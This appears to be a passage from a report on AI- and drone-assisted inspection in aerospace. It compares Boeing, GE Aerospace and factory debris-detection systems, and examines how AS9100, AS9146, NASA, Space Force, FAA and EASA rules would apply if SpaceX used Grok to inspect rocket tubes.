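Scott Belanger, a retired Air Force maintenance officer who works for Boeing, cites studies in which people found 50% of anomalies on average, and says Boeing has raised that to 94% (quoted in Daigle, *307th Bomb Wing jets get innovative treatment*). The same two numbers appear in an Air Force photo caption (Caldwell, 2024, *Boeing displays drone aircraft imagery capability at Dyess*), which probably just repeats what Boeing told the base.

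The 50% figure is believable, since airline inspectors in the FAA's 737 experiment found 46% of the cracks in the test panels. But if the 50% comes from earlier studies, people and software inspected different aircraft, and the software may have had easier damage to find. Belanger also doesn't say how Boeing knew what damage was there, or how many of the boxes were false alarms. SpaceX gives the same figure, 94%, for people working without AI, but dents on a transport aircraft and chips in a tube are too different for the two figures to be compared.

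### Engine inspection at GE Aerospace

GE Aerospace's work is closer to SpaceX's because engine mechanics also rely on borescopes. With its Blade Inspection Tool, a technician photographs the turbine blades, AI helps choose which pictures to review, and the technician judges the blades. The company had used the tool on its GEnx engine for about three years when it began supplying a version for the smaller LEAP engine to more than a dozen of its own workshops and customers (GE Aerospace, 2025). It says the tool is more accurate than a standard borescope inspection but doesn't say by how much.

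The technician makes the final decision on every picture they review, but may never see a crack if the AI leaves out the only picture that shows it.

GE Aerospace has also worked with Waygate Technologies on borescope software that helps inspectors find defects in compressors. The company expects all users to find more defects and tire less, but this is a forecast, not a test result. A GE Aerospace presentation also lists a robotic borescope with AI that helps review the images and write the report.

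Blades suit such software because a turbine stage has dozens of nearly identical ones, and mechanics can turn the rotor so that each passes the camera in the same position. The software can therefore learn in detail what a good blade looks like. A foreign object in a tube, by contrast, can have any shape and lie anywhere.

### What the time savings mean

These are the clearest published times for inspecting by hand and with a machine:

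| Task | Equipment | People's role | By hand | With the system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check of a C-17 | Drone with camera | Maintainers review the findings | 8–9 hours | 3 hours | Daigle |
| Structural and paint damage on Airbus aircraft, Austrian Airlines trial, 2019 | Drone | Technicians supervise the drone | 4–10 hours | Under 2 hours | Ryan |
| Two stages of GEnx turbine blades | Camera with AI image selection | Technician judges the blades | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | GE Aerospace |
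| Full inspection of a C-5 | Drone and robot dog with cameras | Maintainers review the findings | 4–6 weeks | Hours or days (expected) | South |

The savings are large enough that some of them are surely real, but without a control group, nobody can tell how much the drone contributed. A crew that gets a new drone often also gets new procedures and help from the manufacturer's engineers, which could speed up the work by themselves.

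The two times may also cover different work. Boeing's drone checked 34 points on a C-5 in about 10 minutes. Asylon's Anthony McCarty told South that a full manual inspection of the C-5 takes four to six weeks, while Demarest writes that traditional inspections of such aircraft can take hours. An inspection that lasts weeks must include much more than photographing the outside, so the drone flight cannot replace it. Someone also has to review the pictures afterwards.

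Detection is even harder to judge from before-and-after figures. Suppose maintainers record 50 dents on an aircraft in the year before drone inspections begin and 94 in the year after. The drone may have found dents that people used to miss. But the aircraft may also have been damaged more often that year, or the software may have flagged shallow marks that people used to ignore.

To settle this, people and software would have to inspect the same aircraft independently, and none of the figures in the table seems to come from such a trial.

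### Cameras in the factory

By 1999 Boeing had an overhead camera system to look for debris on the line where it made wings for the F/A-18 fighter, according to SAE International's *Video-Based Foreign Object Detection* (1999). The system looked for colours that did not belong on the work surface. This is a simple way to find a scrap of bright plastic on dark carbon fibre, but it would not help find a metal chip on bare metal.

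In 2024, the Canadian company Virtek introduced a more modern version, described in AIN's *AI-based Camera System Pinpoints Foreign Object Debris* (2024). The system uses AI and laser projection to locate debris on composite parts while people are working on them, so they can stop and remove it. It also saves the images for later reference. Debris is easier to find on these parts than in a tube because they lie open under the camera.

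Automating the search for foreign objects could save manufacturers time. A sponsor at Lockheed Martin told students at George Mason University in 2015 that searching by hand took 5% to 10% of every shift. The students studied an alternative that compares X-ray images taken before and after work is done.

Other factory systems check that workers have installed the right parts or followed the right steps. Boeing has inspectors photograph part labels, and software reads the serial numbers and enters them in the aircraft's records. This saves more than 17 hours per aircraft, according to Boeing's *Engineers use photo-driven AI to simplify part validation* (2025). To train the first model, Boeing's engineers took more than 2,250 pictures and labelled nearly 38,100 pieces of text in them by hand. The tool now covers more than 1,400 parts. Unlike a debris detector, it can catch many of its own mistakes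 by comparing what it has read with a list of known part information.

Collins Aerospace has a robot in Singapore that checks the 159 items in an engine-change kit within 20 minutes, according to Aviation Week's *How Robotic Systems Are Making MRO Quicker, Safer*. Counting items this way could also help keep loose parts out of engines. Airbus's innovation centre, Acubed, has developed cameras that recognise steps such as picking up a bracket or turning a screwdriver, and planned to test them at the Airbus factory in Alabama in 2025. Acubed's *Introducing AVIA* projects that they will save each worker at least several minutes a day.

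Companies rarely release the data behind such systems. Argonne National Laboratory developed AI inspection tools with the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems and is making the techniques available to other researchers, but Spirit owns the inspection data, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Argonne AI Tools Power Safer, Faster Aerospace Inspections*. Without that data, outsiders can't check how well the tools worked in the factory.

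### AS9100 and AS9146

AS9100, the aerospace industry's main quality standard, covers the procedures, training, records and internal audits that a company uses to control its work. It does not ban automated inspection or set a detection rate for it. The standard adds nearly 100 aerospace and defence requirements to ISO 9001, which is for companies of every kind, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle Program Quality Management System* (2017).

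Three of its requirements matter most for a system like SpaceX's:

- The company has to prevent, detect and remove foreign objects.
- It has to validate software that automates or monitors production before relying on it, and then maintain it.
- It has to keep evidence that a product meets its acceptance criteria, and a record of who authorised its release.

Grok's result can be part of that evidence, but a person still has to authorise the release. That person doesn't necessarily have to watch the video. A company could validate the software, write a procedure that accepts its "clean" results, and have someone sign on that basis. Auditors would then ask to see the validation, so its quality matters more than whether the inspector is human.

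The current version of AS9100, Revision D, dates from 2016, and IAQG (2025), the industry group that owns the standard, still listed it as current in February 2025. The group originally aimed to publish the standard's successor, IA9100, in 2024, according to NASA's *Status of the Development of IA9100* (2024). One reason for the delay was a new edition of ISO 9001, which came out on 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026). Smithers' *AS9100 D Explained* gives late 2026 as the target for IA9100, with a two-to-three-year transition afterward, while Quality Magazine expects the full update in 2027.

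Companies now often validate a production process by fully checking the first part it produces. QT9 Software, which sells quality-management software, expects the new version of the standard, IA9100, to require stronger evidence. If auditors applied the same thinking to AI inspection, one good result at the start would not be enough to validate it.

AS9146, the standard on foreign objects, covers a prevention programme in which inspection is only one part. A factory that follows the standard must still count its tools, even if it has a better way to search for lost ones.

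### What NASA and the Space Force require

These standards become binding mainly through contracts. NASA says it has included AS9100 in its quality policy since 2005. The military made AS9100 a contractual requirement for the launch programme now called National Security Space Launch, which the Space Force runs.

Customers can add their own requirements, such as NASA's 90/95 criterion, though that one applies to cracks in critical metal parts and not to loose debris. For propellant systems, customers and manufacturers also set cleanliness limits, which can cover particles much smaller than a millimetre. Technicians check these limits by rinsing the part and counting the particles that a filter catches. A camera that can't see such small particles can't replace the rinse, even if it finds every chip.

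The military also certifies rockets before they carry its satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX launch certification to get review by U.S. military watchdog* (2019) reported that the Air Force reviewed the design of SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy under the New Entrant Certification Guide. It certified two Falcon rockets, in May 2015 and June 2018. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* later concluded that officials could improve how they assess rockets with reused components. Inspection is especially important for these rockets because debris can get in during a flight or while technicians prepare them for the next one.

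SpaceX may need a customer's approval to replace inspectors with Grok, depending on the contract. Most Falcon flights carry SpaceX's own Starlink satellites and have no outside customer. SpaceX could therefore use Grok on those flights first and offer the results to NASA and the Space Force as evidence.

### The 2017 audit of SpaceX

The Defense Department's Inspector General has audited SpaceX against an earlier version of the standard, AS9100C. The auditors visited its factory in California and its test site in Texas, as well as facilities of the rival launch company ULA and the engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne. They published their findings in December 2017:

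| Company | Major nonconformities | Minor nonconformities |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 33 | 42 |
| ULA | 21 | 43 |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 14 | 28 |

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. It is major if it is likely to make the quality system fail or reduce its ability to ensure that products meet requirements. The auditors put repeated breaches of the same requirement on a single form, so there were more breaches than the table shows.

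All three companies broke the rule on protecting products, which covers foreign objects. At SpaceX, the auditors found a Merlin engine on a test stand without the proper covers on its exhaust ports and vent tubes. They also found bottles of soda and personal items in areas where SpaceX was supposed to control foreign objects. Aerojet Rocketdyne's test stand was worse, with loose bolts, nuts, tape and animal faeces.

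The DoD Inspector General recommended that the military find the cause of every nonconformity and correct it. The launch programme's office agreed, but the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversaw the contractors' quality work, objected that minor nonconformities did not justify a formal analysis of causes. The Inspector General rejected the objection, and the recommendation was still unresolved when the report came out. Both agencies promised analyses and plans within 90 days, so the report describes intended corrections but doesn't show which ones SpaceX made.

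The findings are too old to be strong evidence about SpaceX's factories today, but they show a limit of automated inspection. Grok might find a bottle cap in a tube, but it would not have kept the bottle out of the controlled area or covered the engine.

### What the FAA examines

The FAA licenses commercial launches, mainly to protect the public. Its current launch rules took effect in 2021 and limit the expected number of public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. They don't require a rocket to reach orbit. The FAA doesn't certify rocket designs the way it certifies airliner designs.

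Debris in an engine matters to the FAA if it could make the rocket endanger people. A license applicant has to estimate how likely its rocket is to fail, and if the rocket has flown at least twice, the estimate must account for all its earlier flights. Better or worse inspection would change that estimate only gradually, as flights succeed or fail. The rules are stricter for safety-critical systems, such as the one that destroys a rocket if it veers off course, and the applicant has to document how it tests them. Using Grok instead of people to inspect an ordinary propellant line would probably not require FAA approval by itself. If debris later caused a crash, investigators would certainly look at how SpaceX had inspected the line.

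The FAA is more closely involved in aircraft maintenance. Mechanics must follow the manufacturer's manual or use another method acceptable to the agency, and an authorised person must approve the aircraft's return to service. GE Aerospace's tool fits these rules easily because a technician still judges the blades. It would be much harder to use a system that passed blades by itself under the same rules.

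Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes three levels of AI. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as a team, and Level 3 acts largely on its own. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only the first two, and in November 2025 it began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The tools from Boeing and GE Aerospace would probably count as Level 1. EASA has no authority over SpaceX's rocket factories, but under its definitions, Grok would probably be Level 3 if it cleared tubes without anyone checking.
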